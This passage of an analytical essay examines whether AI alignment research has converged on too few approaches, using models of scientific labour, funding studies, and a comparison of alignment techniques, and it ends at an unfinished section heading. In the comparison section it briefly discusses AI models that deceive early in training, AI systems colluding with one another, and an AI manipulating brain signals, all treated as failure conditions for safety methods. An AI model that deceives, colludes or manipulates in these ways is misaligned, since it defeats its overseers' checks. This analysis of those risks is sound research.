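Hill and Stein expect the same effect where researchers agree on which projects are promising, lose something by finishing second, and can improve their work by taking longer. Studies of a newly released model probably meet the first condition, because many people can see the same obvious experiments. But the penalty for finishing second may be modest. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that structural biology teams who lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to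 publish, although the winners received more attention.

How much harm a rushed study does also depends on whether others can build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had rushed out a survey of half as many species, someone could have added the rest later. A poor protein structure, by contrast, usually requires a new experiment. Later deposits closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, but by their estimate the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

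Alignment studies differ in how easily later researchers can improve on them. Anyone can add questions to a benchmark, but a team may be unable to redo a careless study of a model's behaviour if the company has withdrawn the model.

### Longer funding and riskier research

If short deadlines discourage unusual research, scientists with more time and more freedom to fail should try more of it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) by comparing two sources of funding for American life scientists.

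| | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Standard National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| What it funds | A person, who can change direction | A project with goals set in advance |
| Response to early failure | Lenient first review, and two years of reduced funding for anyone it drops | Renewal is hard to get without results |
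| Evidence for renewal | Five best papers and a short plan | A long list of achievements |

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prizewinners worked in the same fields but relied mainly on other funding, especially from the NIH. The study gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the institute's scientists before appointment, then compared how the two groups' output changed.

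By their preferred estimate, appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1 per cent. The institute's scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect people who take bigger risks to have more successes and more failures. The scientists' papers also used newer keywords, overlapped about 10 per cent less with their previous subjects, and drew citations from a wider range of journals.

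Of these studies, this one comes closest to the comparison that would most help in alignment research, between similar groups with and without a pressing schedule. It supports the idea that short review cycles discourage exploration. But the institute also provided money, prestige, expert feedback and freedom to change projects, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from time. Per dollar of funding, its scientists published no more papers than the others. The selection panel may also have chosen people who were about to try something new anyway.

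The study measures how far individual scientists explored, which does not necessarily reflect the range of approaches across a whole field. If every alignment researcher received five years of freedom and used it to study the same new behaviour in the same model, each would have changed direction but the field would be no more varied.

Scientists on short grants sometimes take large risks. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three projects, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi recalled that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced good results in time. His case is well known because the project succeeded. Nobody has a comparable record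 of the scientists who followed similar advice, or of those who ignored it and lost their laboratories.

The benefits of longer funding took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after appointment, the institute's scientists and the weighted comparison group had similar results, so a funder that judged the scheme at that point would have seen no improvement. By comparison, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after less than a year.

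### Leading scientists and very large fields

Research can also become concentrated because people defer to whoever leads the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after eminent life scientists died prematurely. The timing of an early death has little to do with the state of the science, so studying these deaths helps separate a leader's influence from other causes of change.

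The working-paper version covers the fields of 452 such scientists. After a scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field, while other researchers published 8.6 per cent more on average. Many of these other researchers were new to the field. Their papers drew on a different body of earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living leader.

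Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin also found that a death did not open every field, because some had intellectual, social and practical barriers. Outsiders entered only where they faced less hostility to ideas from outside the field. If alignment research has similar barriers, slower model releases would not remove them. This supports the argument that alignment research is narrow partly because it is insular.

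Leaders in alignment research can also change their minds, which may open a field more gently. For instance, other groups kept using sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind retreated from them. No single group seems to have controlled that subject as firmly as some life scientists controlled theirs, although one episode is weak evidence.

Size may also make a field hard to redirect. Chu and Evans reported in 2021 that when researchers in a field publish very large numbers of papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and the list of most-cited papers stops changing. They also found that new papers seldom become highly cited, and those that do rarely get there by slowly gathering attention. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they discuss a rival explanation that they could not rule out, which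 is that fields grow and settle on a canon as they age. A small new field may explore several directions until it finds a productive one, and that success then attracts more people.

Alignment research is a small part of machine learning, but it shares conferences, reviewers and readers with the rest of the field. If size is the cause, the large number of AI-assisted papers could make unusual alignment work harder to notice, even when nobody opposes it. However, the evidence is about recognition, and a shared list of famous papers doesn't prove that everyone uses the same approach. Researchers in interpretability and scalable oversight may cite the same paper on RLHF for different reasons.

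### A young field with a possible deadline

Some convergence is normal as a new field develops. *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (Chavalarias and Cointet, 2013) reconstructed the histories of scientific fields from digital libraries and found that a field typically becomes more cohesive after it emerges, then later renews its ideas by splitting or merging with others. Alignment research could be following the same course. If so, convergence would be less surprising, but researchers could still have converged on the wrong ideas. The pattern also offers little guidance to a funder who wants to intervene, and *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* describes the best ways to grow a new field as unclear.

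In most sciences, researchers can return to a neglected idea later. As Klinger and colleagues point out, researchers had many of the main ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and fast enough computers. Alignment researchers may not have decades. If AI too powerful to control has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, a five-year project has only about a one-in-three chance of finishing first. The slow gains seen at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute would then be worth much less in alignment than they were in biology.

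A deadline also makes it more dangerous to choose the wrong approach. Structural biologists could do extra work to replace what they had rushed, and fields that lost a leader had years to develop in new directions. If developers rely on a mistaken safety method when they deploy a very capable system, they may have no time to return to the alternatives. Someone who expects powerful AI soon therefore has reason to avoid slow projects, but also to want several different approaches already under way.

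Finally, most of these studies measure research through papers and citations, which miss much of the work on alignment. A researcher can establish priority with a forum post in an afternoon, before doing a careful study. That might reduce the pressure to rush the study, or it might mean nobody ever writes one. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a method would work on a deceptive AI.

Researchers inside AI companies differ even more from the scientists in these samples. Many never publish their work, and managers, rather than grant reviewers, usually decide whether their projects continue.

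## Models of how researchers divide themselves among approaches

Judging whether a field is too narrow requires some idea of how many people should work on an approach that looks second best. Studies of other sciences show how researchers respond to competition and deadlines, but they don't provide that number. Philosophers and economists have studied this question with simple mathematical models. The models weren't built for alignment research and their numbers are invented, but they help identify which facts matter.

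*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) starts with an imaginary episode in eighteenth-century chemistry. The evidence favours one theory over its rival by 51 to 49 per cent, so every rational chemist works on the favoured theory. An experiment then reverses the odds, and they all switch to the other. No chemist has made a mistake, but anyone in charge of the field would have wanted some chemists working on each theory throughout.

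### How many people the second-best approach deserves

Kitcher describes an approach by the chance that it will succeed if n people work on it. One of the curves he uses rises quickly at first and then levels off:

p(n) = P(1 − e^(−kn))

P is the chance of success with unlimited labour, and k controls how quickly extra people help. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, with k equal to 1/20 for both. With n people on A and the rest on B, the chances of success are:

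A: 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.3(1 − e^(−(100 − n)/20))

If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B).

| People on A and B | A works | B works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.641 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.667 |
| 72 and 28 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.678 |
| 62 and 38 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.682 |
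| 50 and 50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.674 |

The best split is about 62 to 38, even though everyone agrees that A is the better approach. The last 38 people to join A would raise its chance of success by only 0.02. If they worked on B instead, they would give it a 0.26 chance of success, although B's success would add nothing if A also worked.

Any split from 50–50 to 80–20 comes within two percentage points of the best result, and the first ten people to leave A provide more than half of the possible gain. The example therefore supports keeping a reasonable minority on B, but it doesn't show that the field needs to be balanced.

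The size of the field matters more. With these curves, the best plan always puts about 25 more people on A than on B, so a field of 25 or fewer should put everyone on A. But in a field of 1,000, 100 people on B are enough to bring the total within 0.001 of 0.72, the most the two approaches can achieve together, so B would have all the people it could use with only 10 per cent of the field. By this reasoning, the loss of people from agent foundations is more worrying than its falling share of a growing field.

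All of this depends on the shape of the curve. Kitcher also considers approaches that achieve little until enough people work on them. If B were such an approach, the first ten people on it might add almost nothing. Nobody has measured the curve for any approach to alignment.

### Competing for credit

No central planner assigns alignment researchers to approaches. Kitcher asked whether scientists' ambition could divide them well without one. Suppose each successful approach earns a prize, everyone who worked on it has an equal chance of winning, and researchers choose an approach only to improve their own chance. If all 100 researchers are on A, each has a 0.6 per cent chance. The first person to switch to B has a 1.5 per cent chance, so others follow until 72 are on A and 28 are on B, when nobody gains by moving. The field's chance of success is then 0.678, almost as high as under the best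 plan.

Michael Strevens took the argument further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the runners-up were. Strevens argued that this apparently harsh rule is especially good at dividing researchers among programmes. One alternative is to reward people for what they add to their own project's chance of success. In the example, that would put 57 people on A and 43 on B. This is slightly too many on B, because the scheme rewards work on B without allowing for the cases in which A succeeds anyway. According to Strevens, the priority rule draws more people to the stronger project.

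Ambition is less effective at spreading researchers among approaches if each approach needs a critical mass. Suppose each approach needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success and follows Kitcher's slow-starting curve. With everyone on A, a person who moved to B alone would have a 0.1 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 0.6 per cent for staying. At least eight people would have to move together for each to have a better chance than by staying. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in roughly this way. The learning-theoretic agenda has only three full-time equivalents, which may be too few to attract anyone else.

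The models also assume that researchers know what everyone else is doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) drops this assumption. It simulates 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needs more people. The scientists are placed at random points on a surface and can see only colleagues within a certain distance. With full information, most of them chose the harder project, as they should have. When each could see only about 37 per cent of the others, most chose the easier one. When they could see less than about an eighth, nobody chose the harder project. The scientists underestimated how many others were working on the easier project, and so overestimated how much they would add by joining it.

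In the same study, disagreement about how hard the projects were had a smaller effect. It led up to 12 per cent of the 500 scientists to choose the wrong project, always the easier one. With only 50 scientists, too many chose the harder project instead.

Alignment researchers probably see only part of their field too, since companies keep much of their work private. The simulation is therefore a reason to expect researchers to crowd into easier work at any speed of release.

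Muldoon and Weisberg also question what a 0.3 chance of success could mean for a project that people attempt only once. Phlogiston chemistry, for example, rested on false assumptions, so no amount of labour could have made it work. They conclude that such probabilities are best understood as bets, and that scientists will seldom all make the same bets.

Even defenders of the priority rule accept that it can fail. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examines several ways one programme could end up with far too many researchers. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the rule discourages researchers from repeating one another's work. If nobody checks the results, researchers may divide themselves efficiently among approaches whose reported successes are false.

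### Settling on an answer too early

A field can also lose an approach because early results happen to be bad. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in papers from 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) re-examined those papers.

In a medical version of the model, an old drug works for exactly half of patients. A new drug works for 50.1 per cent, but doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug, gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, and shares the results with certain colleagues. If the new drug works for k of the 1,000 patients, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in its favour by:

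(0.501 / 0.499)^(2k − 1000)

Suppose a doctor is 52 per cent confident that the new drug is better, and it then works for only 480 patients. The doctor's confidence falls to 48 per cent, and the doctor goes back to the old drug. Results at least this bad occur about one time in ten, even though the new drug is better.

If every doctor sees every result, a few unlucky trials can persuade all of them to give up the new drug. They already know the old drug's success rate, so nobody collects evidence that could correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, the unlucky results spread slowly and some doctors continue testing the new drug. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right.

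Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings and found that the advantage of limiting communication often disappeared. With six doctors, it was about two percentage points if the new drug worked for 51 per cent of patients, and effectively zero at 53 per cent or more. With 100 doctors and the original success rate of 50.1 per cent, the fully connected group was right 99.12 per cent of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while the sparsely connected group was always right but took 1,977. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data and a small difference between the options, and even then, adding people or data would have worked better.

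The more general finding still held: a temporary spread of opinion helps a group with a difficult problem. Some alignment questions are easy in this sense, such as which of two filters blocks more attacks on a new chatbot, while others are hard, such as whether either filter would stop a deceptive system far more capable than today's. Researchers risk treating the plentiful evidence on easy questions as evidence on hard ones, and abandoning approaches that this evidence does not cover.

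Rosenstock and colleagues warn against using such models to prescribe how a real community should communicate, because its members can't know in advance which of the models' settings match their situation. The result is therefore a poor reason for alignment researchers to share less, but it is a reason not to drop an approach after one or two disappointing studies.

### Searching a landscape of approaches

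Real researchers choose among more than two options, some of which are close variants of others. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) represents possible approaches as points on a map, where height stands for scientific importance. Simulated scientists search the map for peaks. Some ignore their colleagues, some follow paths that others have already taken, and "mavericks" avoid those paths. In the original simulations, the mavericks did much better than the rest and helped followers make progress.

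Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, traced these conclusions to errors in the original work. They argued that seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy, and that the model had not shown a benefit from mixing strategies. They also found reason to doubt that learning from others helps much in complicated landscapes, so their criticism doesn't support following the crowd either.

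The shape of the landscape matters here as much as the difficulty of the problem did in the drug example. Zollman (2025) explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top of a smooth landscape with one peak. On a rugged one, people get stuck on low hills, and a group does better if its members start in different places. In several laboratory experiments, volunteers working on search problems of this kind sometimes did better when they knew less about one another's attempts, because they tried a wider range of solutions.

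If alignment is a rugged problem, the models imply that independent search works better. This is not a reason to fund whatever looks most unusual, since an unusual approach can still be bad.

### What faster rounds do

None of these models gives the field a deadline, but a simpler one can. Suppose a researcher has a known method that pays 0.5 in every round. An untried method has a 0.2 chance of paying 1 in every round, and otherwise pays nothing. One round is enough to find out which. With T rounds left, the expected totals are:

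Use the known method throughout: 0.5T

Try the new method once, and go back if it fails: 0.2T + 0.8 × 0.5(T − 1) = 0.6T − 0.4

Trying the new method is better only if more than four rounds are left. With five rounds left, it raises the expected total from 2.5 to 2.6, but with three left, it lowers the total from 1.5 to 1.4.

Now suppose the deadline is two years away, perhaps because a dangerous system is due to arrive then. If a round takes six months, four rounds remain and the trial isn't worth making. If a round takes two months, 12 remain and the trial raises the expected total from 6 to 6.8. Faster rounds before a fixed deadline therefore favour exploration, contrary to what critics of rapid iteration expect.

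This works only if the trial speeds up too. If a trial takes d rounds, the condition becomes T > 4d. A project that always needs six months takes three of the two-month rounds, so it still isn't worth trying with 12 rounds left. One that needs two years is worthwhile only if the deadline is more than eight years away, however often companies release models. Rapid iteration can encourage people to try many new ideas that they can test on the latest model, without making slow theoretical work any more worthwhile.

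An uncertain deadline gives a similar result. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that time runs out, a lone researcher should be willing to run a trial lasting up to about 15 months.

Frequent reviews, unlike fast experiments, can discourage researchers from trying a new method. A manager who judges people after every round will see an average of 0.5 from those who use the known method and 0.2 from those who try the new one. Researchers who care only about their next review will never experiment if reviews come every four rounds or more often. If researchers lose their jobs after a failed round, trying the new method with T rounds left has an expected total of 0.2T, which is always less than the 0.5T from the known method. This fits the evidence that life scientists took more risks when their funders tolerated early failure.

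A company could therefore release models every two months and still explore widely, as long as it used each release as a chance to experiment and didn't expect every researcher to have a result by then.

Sharing results strengthens the case for exploring. The trial loses an average of 0.3 in its first round. If ten people can all adopt the new method when it works, the group can expect to gain 1 in every later round, so the trial is worthwhile with only two rounds left. But each person would rather somebody else took the risk. Zollman calls exploration a type of public good for this reason, and expects individuals to do too little of it if left to themselves.

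### Why people leave hard problems

Rewards can narrow a field even if nobody changes their mind about what is important. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes two newcomers, each with a few months of support. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the sensors that people rely on have been fooled. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she has no way to make progress, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate and produces something small but tangible. Funders can see his results, so they keep paying him and he stays, though nobody can easily measure whether he has made a catastrophe less likely.

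Over years, this can greatly change how a field's researchers are divided between problems. Suppose ten people start on hard problems every year and ten on easy ones. If 60 per cent of those on hard problems leave each year, compared with 10 per cent of those on easy ones, the numbers will settle at about 17 and 100. About six times as many people would then work on easy problems as on hard ones, even though newcomers split evenly between them.

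Wentworth suspects that other pressures add to this. A company leader who wants to build powerful AI quickly will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory seems compatible with doing so. Newcomers who glimpse the core of a hard problem may reflexively avoid it and justify this later. Wentworth also thinks the field recruits too many ordinary science and engineering students through university effective altruism clubs. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a mostly separate community.

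Wentworth assumes that most researchers work on easy problems that don't matter much, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He explains how narrowing could happen but gives no evidence that it has. His explanation also doesn't depend directly on release schedules. Short grants would favour Bob even if companies stopped releasing models, although each new model gives him something new to test and leaves Alice's problem as hard as before.

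The main reply is that people should consider their chances of success. In a later review of the post, one LessWrong user argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is people correctly prioritising tractable problems. A 10 per cent chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth more, on average, than a 0.1 per cent chance of reducing it by 50 points. Wentworth would presumably answer that most of the easy work doesn't reduce the risk at all, because it doesn't address the problems that survival depends on. They disagree about whether partial progress counts, as Ngo and Shah did over the retreat from theory. The story of Alice and Bob can't settle this, and Wentworth accepts that the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones.

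The reviewer also objected that the field, including many agent foundations approaches, is growing every year. McAleese's headcount supports this for the field as a whole but not for agent foundations. The interpretability researcher Leo Gao, whom the reviewer cites, made a better objection, which is that in many fields bad incentives produce a lot of poor work but a few people do good work anyway. If so, alignment needs enough capable people to stay with the hard problems, whatever their share of the field. The worked example with 1,000 researchers led to the same conclusion.

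Alice may also have been right to leave. She tried, failed, and moved on, as one should under the model with rounds. But one newcomer's failure after a few months is weak evidence about a problem that might take years. If everyone like her leaves at the same point, nobody will collect the evidence that could show they were wrong, as with the doctors who gave up the better drug.

### When agreement is a good sign

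Researchers can also converge on an approach because they have evidence that it is better. Suppose two approaches seem equally likely to be the better one, and five researchers assess them independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly. If all five choose the same approach, the chance that they are right is 98.6 per cent. Researchers who still divided their effort equally would be ignoring good evidence.

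Agreement is much weaker evidence if people are copying one another. Zollman illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces which colour they think is more common. If the first person says "red", the next will usually say "red" too, even after drawing two blues and a red, because the first person's draw favoured red at least as strongly as theirs favours blue. From then on, the announcements reveal very little about what anyone drew, and the whole group can be wrong even though everyone is reasoning correctly. In laboratory versions of this game, groups also failed to make full use of their combined information.

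Researchers' reasons for agreeing therefore matter more than how many of them agree. The doubts about sparse autoencoders deserve some weight because they rest on several partly independent tests. Claims about AI scheming deserve less weight if, as Summerfield and colleagues say, they come mostly from an overlapping group of researchers. Companies agree on using RLHF because it makes chatbots more useful, which is no evidence that it would control a much more capable system.

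Even well-founded agreement about the best approach doesn't mean that everyone should work on it. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with this small minority, even if the evidence at the time was against them. Similarly, in the worked example, 38 of the 100 researchers should work on B even though all 100 know that A is twice as promising.

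### Approaches that fail together

The value of those 38 people also depends on whether A and B fail for separate reasons. Suppose A can work only if one set of assumptions is true, with probability 0.6, and B only if another set is true, with probability 0.3. The labour curves are the same as before.

| How the assumptions are related | Best split | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
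| They are never both true | 57 and 43 | 0.83 |
| They are independent | 62 and 38 | 0.68 |
| B's are true only if A's are too | 100 and 0 | 0.60 |

Kitcher assumed for simplicity that two methods could not both succeed, which is the case that most favours variety. But if method B can work only when method A can, moving researchers from A to B wastes their labour, however different the two methods look.

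The same problem affects developers who use several safety methods at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2026; preprint 2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that if ten methods each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the figure is still 10 per cent. A small overlap in failures can remove most of the benefit. If a condition that defeats all ten methods occurs in 2 per cent of cases, the combined failure rate cannot fall below 2 per cent, even with an eleventh method that has the same weakness.

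A less reliable method can therefore be the better addition. Suppose a developer's existing method fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second method fails 5 per cent of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, then both fail 5 per cent of the time. If the second method instead fails 30 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, then both fail 3 per cent of the time.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including RLHF, its variant with AI feedback, and debate. They also included weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, hoping the model will outperform the supervisor. Representation engineering finds patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing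 goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, then uses their combined work to train a stronger one.

They then judged whether each technique would be vulnerable under seven conditions. "Yes" in the table means that it would be.

| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
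|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or lower performance | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Models learn to deceive early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude with one another | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
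| Checking a task is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Models apply alignment training in dangerous ways to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical answers, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. All three add a training stage to an ordinary language model and depend on a person or an AI being able to judge its output.

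These overlaps can also be used to calculate an effective number of approaches. The similarity between two techniques is the number of conditions that defeat both, divided by the number that defeat at least one. If all seven techniques were equally common and the question marks counted as "No", the effective number would be 2.2. A developer using all seven would then have little more protection against shared failure than one using two completely different techniques.

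That number looks more exact than the judgements behind it. Dung and Mai write that amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, but their table lists it as safe from both. They also describe very high capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. Changing the table to match the text in those three places lowers the effective number to 2.0. The overall pattern stays the same, but the two evidently found it difficult to answer some of their own questions consistently. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

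Some of the answers also rest on very little experience. Nobody has trained a leading model with amplification or built a full Scientist AI. The claim that debate would expose deception relies on mathematical results about idealised debaters. A "Yes" in the table means only that the chance of failure is non-negligible, so a shared weakness could cause failure in one case in ten or one in ten thousand.

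Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that defeats both. But the combination could also fail if two other conditions occur together. Early deception would defeat representation engineering and collusion would defeat debate, and models that deceive people might well collude too.

Dung and Mai left out monitoring, control and safety evaluations, so the real range of protections is wider than these seven. They consider the omitted methods promising additions because they work differently from the seven. AI control, for instance, is designed for models that are already deceptive, and four of the seven techniques in the table fail on such models.

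Cost is the part of the analysis most relevant to rapid iteration. The three techniques that are cheapest to add to existing models have nearly the same weaknesses. Scientist AI and amplification share few of those weaknesses, but would probably make a model more expensive or less capable. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid these drawbacks for fear of falling behind. If they are right, competition between developers will tend to keep methods with different weaknesses out of deployed models.

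## Programmes that fund neglected approaches

If competition keeps costlier safety methods out of commercial models, someone other than the developers may have to pay for research on them. Several governments, philanthropists and non-profits now do so deliberately, looking for neglected approaches, which receive much less money or labour than their possible value justifies.

### The case for paying for variety

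Companies already fund research that improves their products, and they have better access to frontier models than outsiders do, so a charitable grant for the same work may change little. OpenAI partly accepts this argument. When it gave $7.5 million to outside researchers, it wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and heavy computing, while others can explore theory that fits no company's plans. It said such work would matter even if "today's dominant methods turn out not to scale" as expected. The gift also earns OpenAI goodwill, but OpenAI relies on those methods and so has little reason to invent doubts about them.

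Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Timaeus founded Resolution, a non-profit, in June 2026. They believe that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", and that a researcher who joined a company to try something different would struggle to resist the pull of urgent work on the next systems. One founder, Geoffrey Irving, helped to establish RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, so their view is informed. But they were explaining why they had started a separate organisation, and they gave no count of the bets.

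Uncertainty provides another argument. In 2023 AE Studio, a software consultancy that had begun to work on alignment, supported it with a simple calculation. If n neglected approaches each have a chance p of proving crucial, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 independent approaches has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. But nobody knows the chance for each approach, and if it is 0.1 per cent, the figure falls to 9.5 per cent. The figure also falls if the approaches are not independent. If they form ten groups of ten, and those in each group succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, it is 9.6 per cent even at 1 per cent each. The calculation leaves out the cost of funding all 100 well enough to give each its chance.

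An approach may also get little attention because it is weak, and AE Studio's researchers accept that some are neglected for good reason. An approach's history can help readers judge whether its neglect is justified. MIRI spent about three years on its main research push before calling it largely a failure, so people who avoid that programme have some evidence for doing so. Nobody has built a full Scientist AI, so people who avoid that approach are relying on a prediction. A small first grant can test such a prediction if the approach can produce useful results on a small budget.

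Funders who want variety still have to turn down some novel proposals, because some could do harm. AE Studio proposed training AI on signals from people's brains, and a critic objected that the AI might learn to manipulate the signals instead of serving the person. The company replied that current training methods already have this problem to a lesser extent. That is true of RLHF, but it does not make a more direct route to manipulation safer.

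### What specialists think

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas for importance and tractability. All but one of the specialists rated at least one area highly on both. They preferred practical work to theory. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

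These ratings are a poor guide to which approaches are neglected. Evaluations already have more people and money than most other approaches, so a funder who followed the ranking might make the field less varied. Averages also hide disagreement. If half the specialists give an area 10 out of 10 and the other half give it 1, it averages 5.5 and ranks below an area that everyone gives 6. A funder looking for unusual bets might reasonably prefer the area that divides specialists.

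AE Studio surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers in 2024 and found that few thought current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived. The respondents were volunteers, and AE Studio had an interest in the answer because it was promoting alternatives. Even a representative result wouldn't show what to do, because someone who thinks the field is behind could want more approaches, more money for the best existing one, or, like MIRI's leaders, a halt to the development of more capable AI.

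### How a funder could recognise neglect

Funders need an estimate of what the next researcher would add. With the first of Kitcher's curves, where P is an approach's chance of success with unlimited labour and k controls how quickly extra people help, one more person on an approach that already has n people adds about:

P × k × e^(−kn)

Suppose k is 1/20, a popular approach has 100 people and a P of 0.5, and a small one has three people and a P of 0.05. One more person would raise the popular approach's chance of success by about 0.0002 and the small one's by about 0.002. Before rounding, the second increase is 13 times the first, so the small approach is the better choice for that person even though its P is only a tenth as large.

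That conclusion depends heavily on how quickly an approach runs out of useful work. If k is 1/100, so that 100 people are far from enough to do all the useful work, the next person adds nearly four times as much to the popular approach. The popular approach is also the better choice if the small one can achieve nothing without a critical mass. A funder can't measure k, but can ask the people in each approach what they would do with five more colleagues. If the large group gives vague answers and the small group gives specific ones, that would suggest the small approach is neglected.

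The funder should also ask whether the work would happen anyway. Delaney and colleagues' analysis of company incentives is a useful start, but they underestimated how much work companies would do on model organisms, so such forecasts need regular revision. Finally, the funder needs to know why people avoid the approach. Failed experiments are a reason for caution, but a lack of commercial value or of a convenient benchmark is little evidence of whether the approach would work.

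### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with money from governments, charities and companies. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve them before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full versions. AISI funded 60 projects with a total of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

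The project sought people from outside the field. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges open problems by academic discipline, so that an economist or a mathematician can easily find the questions closest to their work. The funded projects come from fields including learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around deployed AI. Part of their work concerns developers' ability to make an AI system forget things on purpose. This isn't possible with an employee, and it may offer new ways to influence the system's behaviour. In another, Eva Silverstein and Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. Many different networks can do equally well on the training data, and nobody can reliably predict which one an ordinary optimiser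 will find. Their method is designed to follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

Neither project is a routine test of the latest chatbot, so the round does seem to have brought in different work. Its effect on alignment is unknown because the public record so far covers only applications, topics and money. AISI judged first-stage proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. The innovation criterion favours new ideas, but feasibility and actionability may count against those that are hardest to specify in advance.

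OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. OpenAI says its gift does not influence the selection. Even so, the project is less independent of the large developers than a purely public programme would be.

UK AISI originally said it would take applications for another round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Members of the team that ran the project had meanwhile left to found Resolution. The departures may have contributed to the change of plan, but neither organisation has given them as the reason. An economist who entered the field through the first round can't count on a second grant from the same source, which matters if unusual research needs years of support.

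### Large grants and scarce people

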